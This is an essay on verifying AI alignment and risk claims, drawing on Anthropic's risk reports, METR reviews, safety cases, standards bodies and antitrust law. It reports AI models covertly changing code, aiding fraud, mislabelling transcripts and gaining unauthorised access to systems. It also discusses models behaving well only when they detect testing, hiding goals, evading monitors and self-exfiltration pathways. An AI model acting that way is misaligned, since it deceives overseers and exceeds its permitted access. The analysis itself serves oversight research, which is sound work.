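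Some websites are also hard to verify page by page because of their size, as the W3C's *Challenges with Accessibility Guidelines Conformance and Testing, and Approaches for Mitigating Them* (2020) explains. A large online shop may change thousands of pages before an evaluator has finished the first hundred. The W3C's evaluation method, *WCAG-EM 2.0*, therefore uses a representative sample. The original version, from 2014, added some randomly chosen pages. If these revealed a kind of problem that the evaluator's own selection had missed, the selection was too narrow. AI testers could similarly compare their invented scenarios with randomly chosen sessions from real use.

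### Four kinds of alignment claim

Suppose an AI agent runs a company's servers, and another program monitors the agent. The developer could make any of these claims:

- **Behaviour on a test:** "In 1,000 test runs, the agent never switched off the monitor."
- **Disposition:** "The agent does not switch off monitors."
- **No hidden goal:** "The agent has no goal that would lead it to switch off a monitor when it could get away with it."
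- **Low overall risk:** "The agent is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe."

Another laboratory can check a claim about behaviour by repeating the test, if the protocol is clear enough. For example, in simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, leading models covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence later decisions. The results show that the models can behave this way, but not how often they do so in ordinary work.

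The disposition includes what the agent does on servers that nobody tested. An agent that switches off the monitor in 3 of every 1,000 sessions has about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 test runs without doing it. If customers start 100,000 sessions a day, it will switch off the monitor in about 300 of them. Even this calculation assumes that the test sessions resemble the real ones.

A model that recognises tests undermines that assumption. Suppose the agent recognises 90% of the test sessions and always behaves well in them, but misbehaves in 5% of the rest. The testers will record misbehaviour in 0.5% of sessions. If real sessions never look like tests, customers will see misbehaviour in 5% of sessions, ten times the rate the testers recorded.

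A model that mistakes reality for a test can also do harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The behaviour is not in dispute, but it is much less clear whether the models are disposed to break into systems, because a model might have refused if told that the targets were real.

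METR (2026) gave little weight to benchmarks of such tendencies in its June progress report and examined incidents instead. It rated each incident by how deceptive the agent was and how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted. Incidents come from more varied situations than a benchmark, but people have to notice them, and deciding whether an agent acted knowingly requires a judgement about what it understood.

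Good behaviour is even weaker evidence about hidden goals, because an agent that is waiting for an opportunity to pursue one will behave well too. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 2% chance that an agent has a hidden goal. Suppose also that an agent with such a goal has a 90% chance of passing all the tests, and that an agent without one always passes. If the agent passes them all, the reviewer's estimate should fall only to about 1.8%.

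Evidence from inside the model may help more. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using the training data and the model's internal activity among other evidence. The fourth team, like most customers, could only send the model messages, and it failed. The experiment is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the goal, and the training data contained clues to it. A goal that emerged by accident might leave fewer clues. A team that finds nothing also cannot tell whether the model has no hidden goal or has one that the team's methods cannot detect.

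A claim of low overall risk is the hardest to check in full because it depends on the model's goals, its abilities, the safeguards around it and the ways it could do damage. For a weak model, however, it can be the easiest claim to support, since the developer does not need to know the model's goals if it cannot do serious harm.

### Anthropic's claim about July 2026

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., October 2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's deployed models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR (2025) agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was that Claude Opus 4 might be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not make obvious. METR considered this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

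Anthropic's August 2026 report covers much stronger models as they stood on 15 July, including Model 2, which the company used only internally. The report, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls a computation inside the model misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person "with full understanding of the situation" would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for its models. This definition covers scheming that leaves no visible trace, but it is far from operational, because full understanding may require tools that nobody has built yet.

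Anthropic then makes its case in eight numbered claims. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as reasoning that does not show in their written thoughts, and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It considers severe misalignment that appears in many situations very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also considers the expected harm from unnoticed misalignment in particular contexts low, though with less confidence. It argues that safeguards would probably stop much of the remaining danger. The last two claims are that Anthropic has considered enough ways a catastrophe could happen and that the risk from someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low. Together, the arguments supported a "very low" risk rating, but Anthropic chose "low" to allow for uncertainty.

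Mowshowitz largely accepts the conclusion but doubts several steps. A model might misbehave when it is confident that nobody is testing it. Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe, from a model planting flaws in safety research to a model copying itself out of the company, but a real disaster might follow a different one. The list also focuses on intentional harm, although an agent can do great damage while pursuing another goal.

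He also doubts the argument that safeguards would limit the harm from pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about. If the misalignment escaped every check, the safeguards have already failed at least once. A developer therefore cannot assume that the share of ordinary incidents its monitors catch also applies to a model that has learned to avoid those monitors.

The cybersecurity incidents are evidence of how much Anthropic would notice. It found the first three by searching about 141,000 test transcripts after the fact. That search missed some transcripts, and Anthropic came across the fourth incident only in August, while preparing material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. That is reassuring about those transcripts, but the incidents had gone unnoticed, one of them since January.

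### METR agrees for a different reason

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's judgement on 20 October. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal it if the risk were higher. Examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version made them think that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

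So METR accepted the conclusion but not much of the argument. The two explanations for the low risk lead to different predictions about the next model. If the risk is low because the models are well aligned, a successor trained in the same way might be almost as safe. If it is low because the models have limited capabilities, a more capable successor could be much riskier. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model is severely misaligned, a 5% chance that such a model is able to cause a catastrophe and tries to, and a 10% chance that the safeguards then fail. The risk is 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. If a successor's greater capability raises the 5% to 50%, the risk rises to 1 in 1,000, even though its alignment and the safeguards are no worse.

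For its review, METR read Anthropic's internal report but did not investigate the models themselves, and it describes the work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but removed nothing. METR made only small changes after Anthropic's comments and did not change its conclusions.

A month earlier, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too close to the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges also argues that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. The review's bluntness is some evidence that these ties did not soften METR's judgement. It doesn't answer the complaint about authority, because readers would never have seen a review that Anthropic had vetoed.

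### The claim as a conformance claim

As an illustration, the following table rewrites Anthropic's claim with the five parts the W3C requires and adds the reviewer. Neither Anthropic nor METR has made a claim in this form, and the figure for the level is invented.

| Part | Illustrative entry | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Models and safeguards as of 15 July 2026 | Only from Anthropic's records |
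| Standard | The definitions in Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 | They can read them, but cannot tell whether every computation fits |
| Level | "Low", meaning less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year | No |
| Scope | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2; the eight listed pathways; no honest mistakes | Only with access to the models |
| Relied on | Weak covert capabilities; working monitors, isolation of agents and code review | Partly, with access |
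| Reviewer | METR, using the internal report; Anthropic could veto publication | Yes, from METR's disclosure |

The "relied on" entry would add the most. A website owner lists JavaScript because the page may fail without it. Anthropic would list the conditions that its claim of low risk depends on, and the claim would lapse if any of them changed. For example, if a new model could do complex reasoning without writing it down, Anthropic would have to make the argument again, even if nobody had seen the model misbehave.

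A precise standard also prevents confusion between versions. METR published an original and an updated review of one section of Anthropic's February report, and it directs readers to the original for its view of the text it first received. A reader told only that METR "reviewed the February report" cannot tell which review the writer means.

But the form cannot supply missing evidence. A year without a catastrophe is almost no evidence about the level of risk, since such a year would occur 99.99% of the time if the yearly risk were 1 in 10,000 and 99% if it were 1 in 100. Nobody can search for a ninth pathway until someone thinks of it. An outsider who finds no sign of misalignment still cannot provide the "full understanding" that the definition requires.

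Some supporting claims would be easier to check. For example, an independent team could plant 500 harmful actions in ordinary work without warning the staff who run Anthropic's monitors, and Anthropic could then state what share the monitors caught. Another team could repeat the test. The result would be weak evidence of how well the monitors catch a model that hides its actions better than the team did, but it would replace the claim that "the monitors work" with one that could be shown to be false.

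### Who may call a model "open source"?

A company can still use a favourable word in its own way even when the word has a good definition. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit, has maintained the usual definition of open-source software since 1998, under which anyone may use, study, change and share the software. In October 2024 the OSI published version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition, which extends those freedoms to AI systems.

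The Open Source AI Definition, published by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), requires a developer to release the model's weights and the code used to train and run it. The developer doesn't have to publish the training data, but must describe it in enough detail for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system". The OSI made this compromise partly because developers may be legally unable to share some data, such as medical records. Requiring them to release all training data would have excluded any model trained on such data.

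Critics, including the Software Freedom Conservancy, replied that people cannot fully study or change a model without its training data. Finding out why a model gives bad medical advice, for example, may require examining that data. The test of a "substantially equivalent" system is also hard to apply, because rebuilding a large model can cost millions of dollars and two training runs never produce exactly the same model.

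The Free Software Foundation would not call a system free unless its training data were free too, but it accepted that a developer might have good moral reasons to withhold personal medical data. A system could therefore fail to qualify as free without its developer having done anything wrong. If people treated "aligned" the same way, they would fight over it less, and a developer could admit that it had not shown a model to be aligned while still arguing that a limited use was justified.

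The OSI judged that models such as OLMo and Pythia met the definition and that Meta's Llama 2 did not. Meta's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Meta disagreed with the definition and went on calling its Llama models open source. The OSI had been unable to register "open source" as a trademark in the 1990s because the phrase was too descriptive, so it could do little except object.

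The European Union's AI Act exempts some open-source models from certain duties, so calling a model open source can also save a company work. But the Act sets its own conditions rather than relying on the OSI's definition. A body that wanted to control the use of "aligned" would have the same trouble, because it is an ordinary English word. It would do better to register a distinctive mark, license it only for claims with a date, scope and reviewer, and withdraw it if a condition was no longer met.

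### Safety cases

Some industries use safety cases instead of checklists. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. The operator must identify its platform's dangers and explain how it controls them, and it cannot operate the platform until the regulator accepts the case.

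Joshua Clymer and colleagues adapted the idea in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024). A developer can argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop the model from causing one, or that the model would not try. For very advanced systems, a developer might also rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have proved trustworthy. Anthropic's eight claims combine the first three arguments. METR mainly accepted the argument from inability, which will get weaker as models improve.

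A safety case suits alignment better than a checklist in one respect, because the dangers depend on the model and where it is deployed. An agent with access to its developer's code can do things a chatbot cannot. Developers could also train models to pass a fixed list of tests. With a safety case, a reviewer can challenge the most important step in the argument and ask what would follow if it were wrong.

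A safety case can still hide a weak argument. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger and was "a lamentable job from start to finish". Many of those involved had already assumed the Nimrod was safe because of its record of some thirty years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. AI developers could make the same mistake if they decided to release a model first and then looked for reasons.

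Safety cases are also hard to compare. If two developers each write 180 pages, a customer will struggle to tell which model is safer. Two claims of level AA at least refer to the same criteria. The best arrangement is probably a safety case that begins with a one-page claim in the form shown above and uses repeatable tests where possible. Two reviewers would study it separately, publish their objections before conferring, and name the step in the argument they trust least.

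Someone would also need the power to reject a developer's argument. California's SB 53 does not require anyone to accept that argument before the developer releases a model. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports, but according to Mowshowitz it did not ask for one of the August report. Anthropic could go on using the models even if METR called the evidence far from adequate.

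## How far the comparison with internet standards holds

The IETF cannot force a company to follow its standards either, yet nearly everyone who builds internet software follows the important ones. AI developers might also adopt a shared definition of "dangerous" voluntarily, but only if they have similar reasons to.

### Who draws the comparison

*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) argues that international standards could spread safe practices and build trust between rival laboratories and states. A laboratory that publicly commits to a standard tells its rivals something about how it works without revealing its research. Cihon focused mainly on ISO and the engineers' association IEEE, and pointed out that international bodies had spread cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries. But Cihon warned that market forces would not spread standards for fundamental research, because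 it is too far from being sold for customers to demand such standards.

Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues (2023) reported in *Repurposing the Wheel* on workshops that looked for lessons in banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity, green buildings and medical devices. They blamed the slow arrival of AI standards partly on the lack of an agreed definition of AI, and recommended that government agencies retest AI systems as the systems change. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) added the internet and nanotechnology to these precedents in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*. One of their lessons is to set definitions and measurements early.

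Mallik Tatipamula of Ericsson and Vinton Cerf, who helped design TCP/IP, call for an "IETF for AI" in CACM's *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?* They mainly want AI agents and models from different companies to work together, under rules that no single company or government controls. Bucknall and colleagues also compare protocols, but they note that public money funded the early internet over decades, while companies have built AI agent protocols in months. They draw ideas from the IETF but do not propose copying it.

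None of these writers claims that the IETF's methods would settle what counts as a dangerous capability. Someone who wanted to reach that conclusion from the internet's record would need a stronger argument, with roughly these premises:

1. Companies gain from agreeing on a definition, because incompatible products are useless to them.
2. A bad definition soon causes visible trouble.
3. Outsiders can inspect whatever the definition describes.
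4. A company that ignores the definition mainly hurts itself.
5. There is time for years of drafting.
6. Expertise and successful results give the standards body enough legitimacy.

If all six held for AI, an open and voluntary body could probably settle the disputed terms.

### Do companies gain from agreeing?

Suppose two makers of email software prefer different formats. Each would earn $100 million a year if its own format became the standard, $80 million if the other's did, and almost nothing if their customers could not write to each other. Each would therefore rather accept the other's format than have no standard.

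An AI developer's position can be different. Suppose a precise threshold for biological weapons would cost it $200 million in safeguards and delays, and bring in $50 million from cautious customers. Agreeing to the threshold would leave the developer $150 million worse off. Its model works just as well with a vague threshold, which it can interpret in its own favour.

Developers have some reasons to agree. If one company's model caused a disaster, legislators would probably impose strict rules on every developer. A developer also loses fewer customers to cheaper rivals when those rivals must pay for the same safeguards, which may be part of the appeal of OpenAI's proposal for shared limits. But this second benefit depends on nearly every serious rival joining and keeping its word, while two email companies gain as soon as they agree with each other.

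The premise is more plausible for evaluation protocols. Customers want results they can compare, and a developer would rather run one accepted test than ten slightly different ones. Even there, a developer that expects to do badly on the accepted test would prefer a different one.

The premise failed for Do Not Track because advertisers expected to lose money from a strict meaning of "tracking". If capability thresholds resemble Do Not Track more than email, the comparison with internet standards can be apt and still give reason to expect failure.

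### Would anyone notice a bad definition?

When browsers implement a standard differently, users soon see broken pages. But if a capability threshold lets a dangerous model through, there may be no visible harm for years, and the first sign of the problem could be an attack.

When a threshold is too strict, developers have to delay harmless models and will complain immediately. This makes it risky for a standards body to revise its threshold each year by correcting reported mistakes. It will hear about nearly all the harmless models that the threshold held back, but few of the dangerous ones that it missed. Each revision may be reasonable given the complaints, but together they will tend to loosen the threshold.

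The early internet also had faults that took years to become obvious. Engineers specified TCP/IP in September 1981 for a small community whose members mostly trusted one another. As Bucknall and colleagues recount, in November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a self-copying program that disabled more than 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those on the internet. Around the same time, Steve Bellovin described serious security flaws in the protocols. Looking for such flaws before attackers use them has since become a profession.

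AI testers can look for bad definitions in the same way. They could train a model to be good at a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, then see whether the proposed test detects the ability. If it doesn't, they have found a fault without waiting for a disaster. But they would have to keep repeating the exercise. Bucknall and colleagues point out that people's susceptibility to scams stays fairly constant, while the weaknesses of AI agents can change each time a developer updates the underlying model.

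### Can outsiders inspect what they are defining?

Anyone can buy a router or download a browser and test it against the specification. But the most capable AI models may run only inside the company that built them, and some of the evidence about their abilities is secret for commercial or security reasons. Even when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they included only models that were already public, perhaps partly because of competition law, according to an analysis cited by ICLE, a research centre on law and economics.

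Standards bodies have long coped with some secrecy. Microsoft did not publish Internet Explorer's source code, but anyone could check how the browser displayed a page. Similarly, outsiders can check much of what a released model does without seeing its weights, but they cannot check whether it has hidden goals that way.

Outsiders could also test whether a definition of dangerous hacking is clear by applying it to models with downloadable weights. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in mid-2026 that such models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026). The results would therefore usually come some months after a closed model had reached the same level, so the method is better for improving a definition than for deciding whether to release a particular model.

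### Who gets hurt when a company ignores the definition?

If a company invents its own way of sending email, its customers can't reach people on other services. This makes voluntary adoption a useful test of a standard. Nottingham (2024), in *There Are No Standards Police*, calls it a "proving function" and says that for every success like HTTP, there are hundreds of published standards that hardly anyone adopted. Because those failures do little damage, the IETF does not have to get everything right, and its process can be lighter than a government's.

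A developer that ignores a capability threshold may gain a lead over its rivals while other people bear most of the extra risk. Low adoption would then be poor evidence that the threshold was wrong, because developers might have ignored it either for being badly written or for being strict enough to work.

Some internet standards also protect people beyond those who adopt them, and adoption of these has often been slow. Networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach, and a false announcement can send traffic to the wrong place. A system called RPKI lets networks check whether an announcement comes from the rightful holder of an address. A network that does not check can help spread false announcements that disrupt others. Bucknall and colleagues report that RPKI has only recently reached 50% coverage, partly because so many organisations had to coordinate.

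Carelessness can hurt an AI developer's own reputation somewhat when it is visible, such as when a chatbot insults customers. But customers will rarely know that a company set its biological-weapons threshold too high, and most of them would get the same service either way. Voluntary adoption is therefore unlikely to be enough for thresholds without some outside pressure.

### Is there time?

IETF documents published in 2022 had typically taken 1,170 days from first draft to publication. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. If that pace continued for 1,170 days, the length would double about 9.6 times. A working group that started when models could complete one-hour tasks would publish when models could complete tasks of nearly 800 hours, or about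 20 working weeks.

Bucknall and colleagues report that the Model Context Protocol had more than 70,000 servers about 15 months after its release, while the internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers. A group drafting rules for agents at the IETF's usual pace might find that everyone had already adopted something else.

However, people can use a draft long before it becomes a standard. Chrome and Firefox supported draft versions of Encrypted Client Hello while the IETF was still revising the text. Evaluators could likewise start applying a draft definition to current models within a few months.

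Governments are not necessarily faster than the IETF. Presenters at one workshop reported by Narayanan and colleagues said that an American workplace safety rule can take 10 to 12 years. The IETF's slowness is therefore a good reason to shorten its procedure, but weak evidence that a legislature or regulator would finish sooner.

### Is expertise enough to make the body legitimate?

Bucknall and colleagues borrow three kinds of legitimacy from political science. Input legitimacy comes from letting the people affected influence decisions, output legitimacy from decisions that serve those people, and throughput legitimacy from a transparent and accountable process. The IETF relies mainly on output legitimacy. Its standards help email work for billions of people who have never heard of it.

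A body that set capability thresholds could not easily show its results, because nobody can count the disasters a threshold prevented. It would also have to decide how much risk to accept, which expertise cannot settle. In *Bridging the Gap Between Standards and Policy* (2025), Nottingham argues that technical experts are good at weighing technical arguments but usually cannot reach consensus when social values directly conflict. It is also hard to justify handing a contentious public decision to a body that does not represent the public.

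One answer is to give the body only the technical part of the work. Nottingham describes a "configuration layer" between lawmakers and engineers, a separate forum that decides how existing technology can meet a stated policy goal but cannot change the goal or the technology. At an IETF meeting in 2025, the European Commission explained plans for such a forum on internet security.

For AI, a legislature might decide what yearly risk of a mass-casualty attack it would accept. A technical body would define and test measures of a model's biological abilities. A forum would then decide which score on which test corresponds to the legislature's limit. This would still take a lot of judgement, since nobody can calculate the probability of an attack from a biology score, but people would at least know which body was responsible for each part of the decision.

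Nottingham also advises lawmakers not to name a standard in advance. Naming one early invites the kind of fight over wording that has held up the AI Preferences group. It is better to wait until a voluntary standard has worked in practice, then treat conformance as initial evidence that a company has met its legal duty. Accessibility followed roughly this course, as the W3C developed its guidelines years before regulators relied on them.

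This advice is harder to follow with AI. It assumes that lawmakers have time to wait and that adoption shows whether a standard is good, and both assumptions are doubtful for capability thresholds. The advice suits evaluation protocols much better, because laboratories could try several and a regulator could later accept the ones that different teams had managed to repeat.

### Three bodies with more power than the IETF

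Several of these problems exist because no one has the power to make companies follow the rules. Three other arrangements provide some of that power in different ways.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | What happens to a company that ignores them | What happens if the experts disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | Anyone who takes part | It may lose compatibility | There is no standard |
| European harmonised standards | National experts, at the Commission's request | It must show in another way that it obeys the law | The Commission can write its own specification |
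| CA/Browser Forum | Certificate companies and browser makers | Browsers can reject its certificates | Browser makers can impose their own rule |
| Government AI institutes | Officials and their scientists | Usually nothing, unless a law adds a penalty | The institute chooses a method |

The EU's AI Act sets general duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write harmonised standards that supply the details. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the duties it covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't must show in another way that it meets those duties.

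The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, but the work ran far behind schedule. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC allowed committees to skip a final vote and gave the most delayed drafts to small groups of experts. The first harmonised standard, on how a company manages the quality of its high-risk systems, reached the Official Journal a year later, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026). On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for more openness about how the organisations write these standards, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

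If the experts cannot agree on how to show that a type of system is safe, the standard can leave that type out. A company then gets no presumption of compliance and has to satisfy the law by another route, which may include an outside assessment. If it fails, it cannot legally sell the system. So disagreement among the experts can make it harder or impossible for a company to sell its system, whereas disagreement at the IETF leaves everyone free to carry on.

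The EU weakened this pressure by postponing the deadline, partly because the standards were late. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the main duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and others in August 2028. A strict default protects the public only if legislators keep it when the standards are late. The standards also cover particular uses of AI, and do not define when a general model becomes too dangerous to release.

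**The CA/Browser Forum.** Secure websites get certificates from companies called certificate authorities. If one authority is careless, a criminal can obtain a certificate in a bank's name and impersonate the bank, even if the bank uses a careful authority. As with AI, one company's carelessness can hurt people who never dealt with it. Since 2005, authorities and browser makers have negotiated common rules in the CA/Browser Forum. A change needs the support of two thirds of the voting authorities and more than half of the voting browser makers.

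Browser makers' decisions matter more than the votes. In 2019 the authorities voted down a proposal to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 825 days to 398. A few months later, Apple announced that its browser would reject new certificates that lasted longer than 398 days. Other browser makers followed, and the authorities had to comply. Browser makers can also expel an authority, as they did with Symantec after it issued certificates without proper checks, and they have used their power to reduce secrecy. Since 2018, Chrome has required authorities to record new certificates in public logs, so anyone can look for false ones.

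AI has no exact counterpart to the browser, but a few companies rent out most of the computers that AI developers need. These cloud companies could refuse to run a model without a valid test report, and large customers or insurers could make similar demands. However, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run the largest clouds, have a conflict of interest because they also build AI models or own stakes in companies that do. Some browser makers also have a conflict because they issue certificates, but certificates are a small part of their business.

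A government institute such as Britain's can examine secret evidence, and it can choose a test method without waiting for rival companies to agree. It also answers to an elected government. But it still depends on the companies for access. Just Security describes an American executive order that asks for a voluntary 30-day government review before a developer releases a frontier model.

Governments have other powers that they can use without an agreed definition. Earlier in 2026, concern about the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models led the US government to place export controls on them for 18 days. A developer that fears sudden intervention may prefer a published threshold, even a fairly strict one, that it can plan around. That gives companies a better reason to agree than the hope of a good reputation. The main weakness is that a new government can change an institute's priorities.

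### Why competition law treats standards bodies differently

A body that brought AI developers together to define dangerous models would have to consider competition law. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their harm to competition against their benefits. A few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se, meaning that courts consider no justification for them.

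When competitors agree on the shape of a plug, they limit what each of them can sell, but customers gain because every plug fits. In 2004 Congress guaranteed that courts would judge standards bodies by the rule of reason when they develop standards. The law's findings, reproduced on govinfo, cite the fair procedures in Circular A-119, including notice to everyone affected and a balance of interests. These procedures make it harder for a few companies to use a standard against a competitor, and they leave a record that a court can check. As the FTC points out, the protection covers the standards body but not the companies that take part.

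The procedures help prevent interested parties from packing a vote, as happened at the National Fire Protection Association in 1980. The association was due to vote on allowing plastic tubes for wires in buildings, where nearly all tubes were steel. *Understanding "Balance" Requirements for Standards-Development Organizations* (Contreras, 2019) describes how the largest maker of steel tubes and its allies packed the meeting with new members, whose only task was to vote against plastic. They won by four votes, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the steel company was not immune from antitrust liability. An IETF chair could have ignored the recruits, so judging arguments instead of counting votes may offer some legal protection as well.

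A closer precedent is the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), which wrote rules for testing antivirus products and most of whose members made such products. In 2018 a testing company, NSS Labs, sued AMTSO and several of those members, alleging that they had used a voluntary testing standard to organise a boycott of testers who would not follow it. The US Department of Justice argued that a body with so few testers might not be balanced enough to qualify for protection under the 2004 law. According to TechTarget, the court dismissed the claims in August 2019, partly because NSS Labs had not shown harm to the market. NSS Labs filed an amended complaint, then dropped the case that December.

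A group of AI developers that wrote the rules for testing their own models would invite the same complaint. Reserving seats for evaluators and the public would help, but perhaps less than it seems. Contreras notes that one American standards body requires users and others to match or outnumber producers on its voting committees, but that smaller groups, drawn mostly from industry, do much of the drafting.

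### Agreeing on a word and agreeing to stop

Agreeing on what "dangerous" means is much safer legally for AI developers than agreeing to stop when a model is dangerous. An agreement among competitors to stop developing or releasing products looks like a limit on output. Felstead explains that the risk depends on how the pause is arranged. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little to object to. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can trigger a pause, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct agreement. However, one company's failed test still holds back another company's product. A formal agreement to pause is the riskiest. The features that would make it credible, such as verification and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that it existed.

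Safety may not be an adequate defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, given the scale of the possible harm, but their lawyers would have to plan for years of litigation.

The question became practical on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals that day. Less than a week later, four subscribers to AI services sued the companies, claiming they had made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of subscriptions (*Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, Fortune,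 2026).

The plaintiffs object to "collective restraint", not to each company slowing down on its own, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Public support for a proposal is weaker evidence of an agreement than a contract, but an agreement is easier to allege when executives answer one another within hours. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety discussions, and Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption to start work.

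Competition experts have mostly opposed a special antitrust exemption. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published in November, collects anonymous answers from a group of them. Most thought existing law was adequate but would welcome guidance from the authorities, such as letters stating whether they would challenge a particular plan. One suggested that a standards body could handle safety concerns within current law. Another warned that industries had often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. The Chamber represents businesses and did not say how many experts replied, so the answers show a range of opinion but can't be treated as a survey.

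Others doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

The best argument for new legislation is that guidance binds only the agencies that issue it, so customers and state governments could still sue. A formal request for guidance can also take months. The article in Just Security therefore supports a bill, introduced in July 2026, that would protect companies acting in good faith against a list of serious AI risks. The bill would also let companies coordinate a delay if they notified the Department of Justice first. The writers are not neutral, because they developed an earlier version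 of the proposal and advised the bill's sponsors, but their point about private lawsuits became stronger when the subscribers sued in September.

Under current law, a body that only defined terms would be safest publishing its definitions and tests and letting each company decide separately how to respond to the results. Nottingham notes that standards bodies are a "safe space" for competitors partly because adoption is voluntary. If the members bound one another to act when a model crossed a threshold, they would risk losing that protection. A legislature could require companies to act instead. As Felstead points out, companies that stop because a statute requires it are plainly not conspiring with one another.
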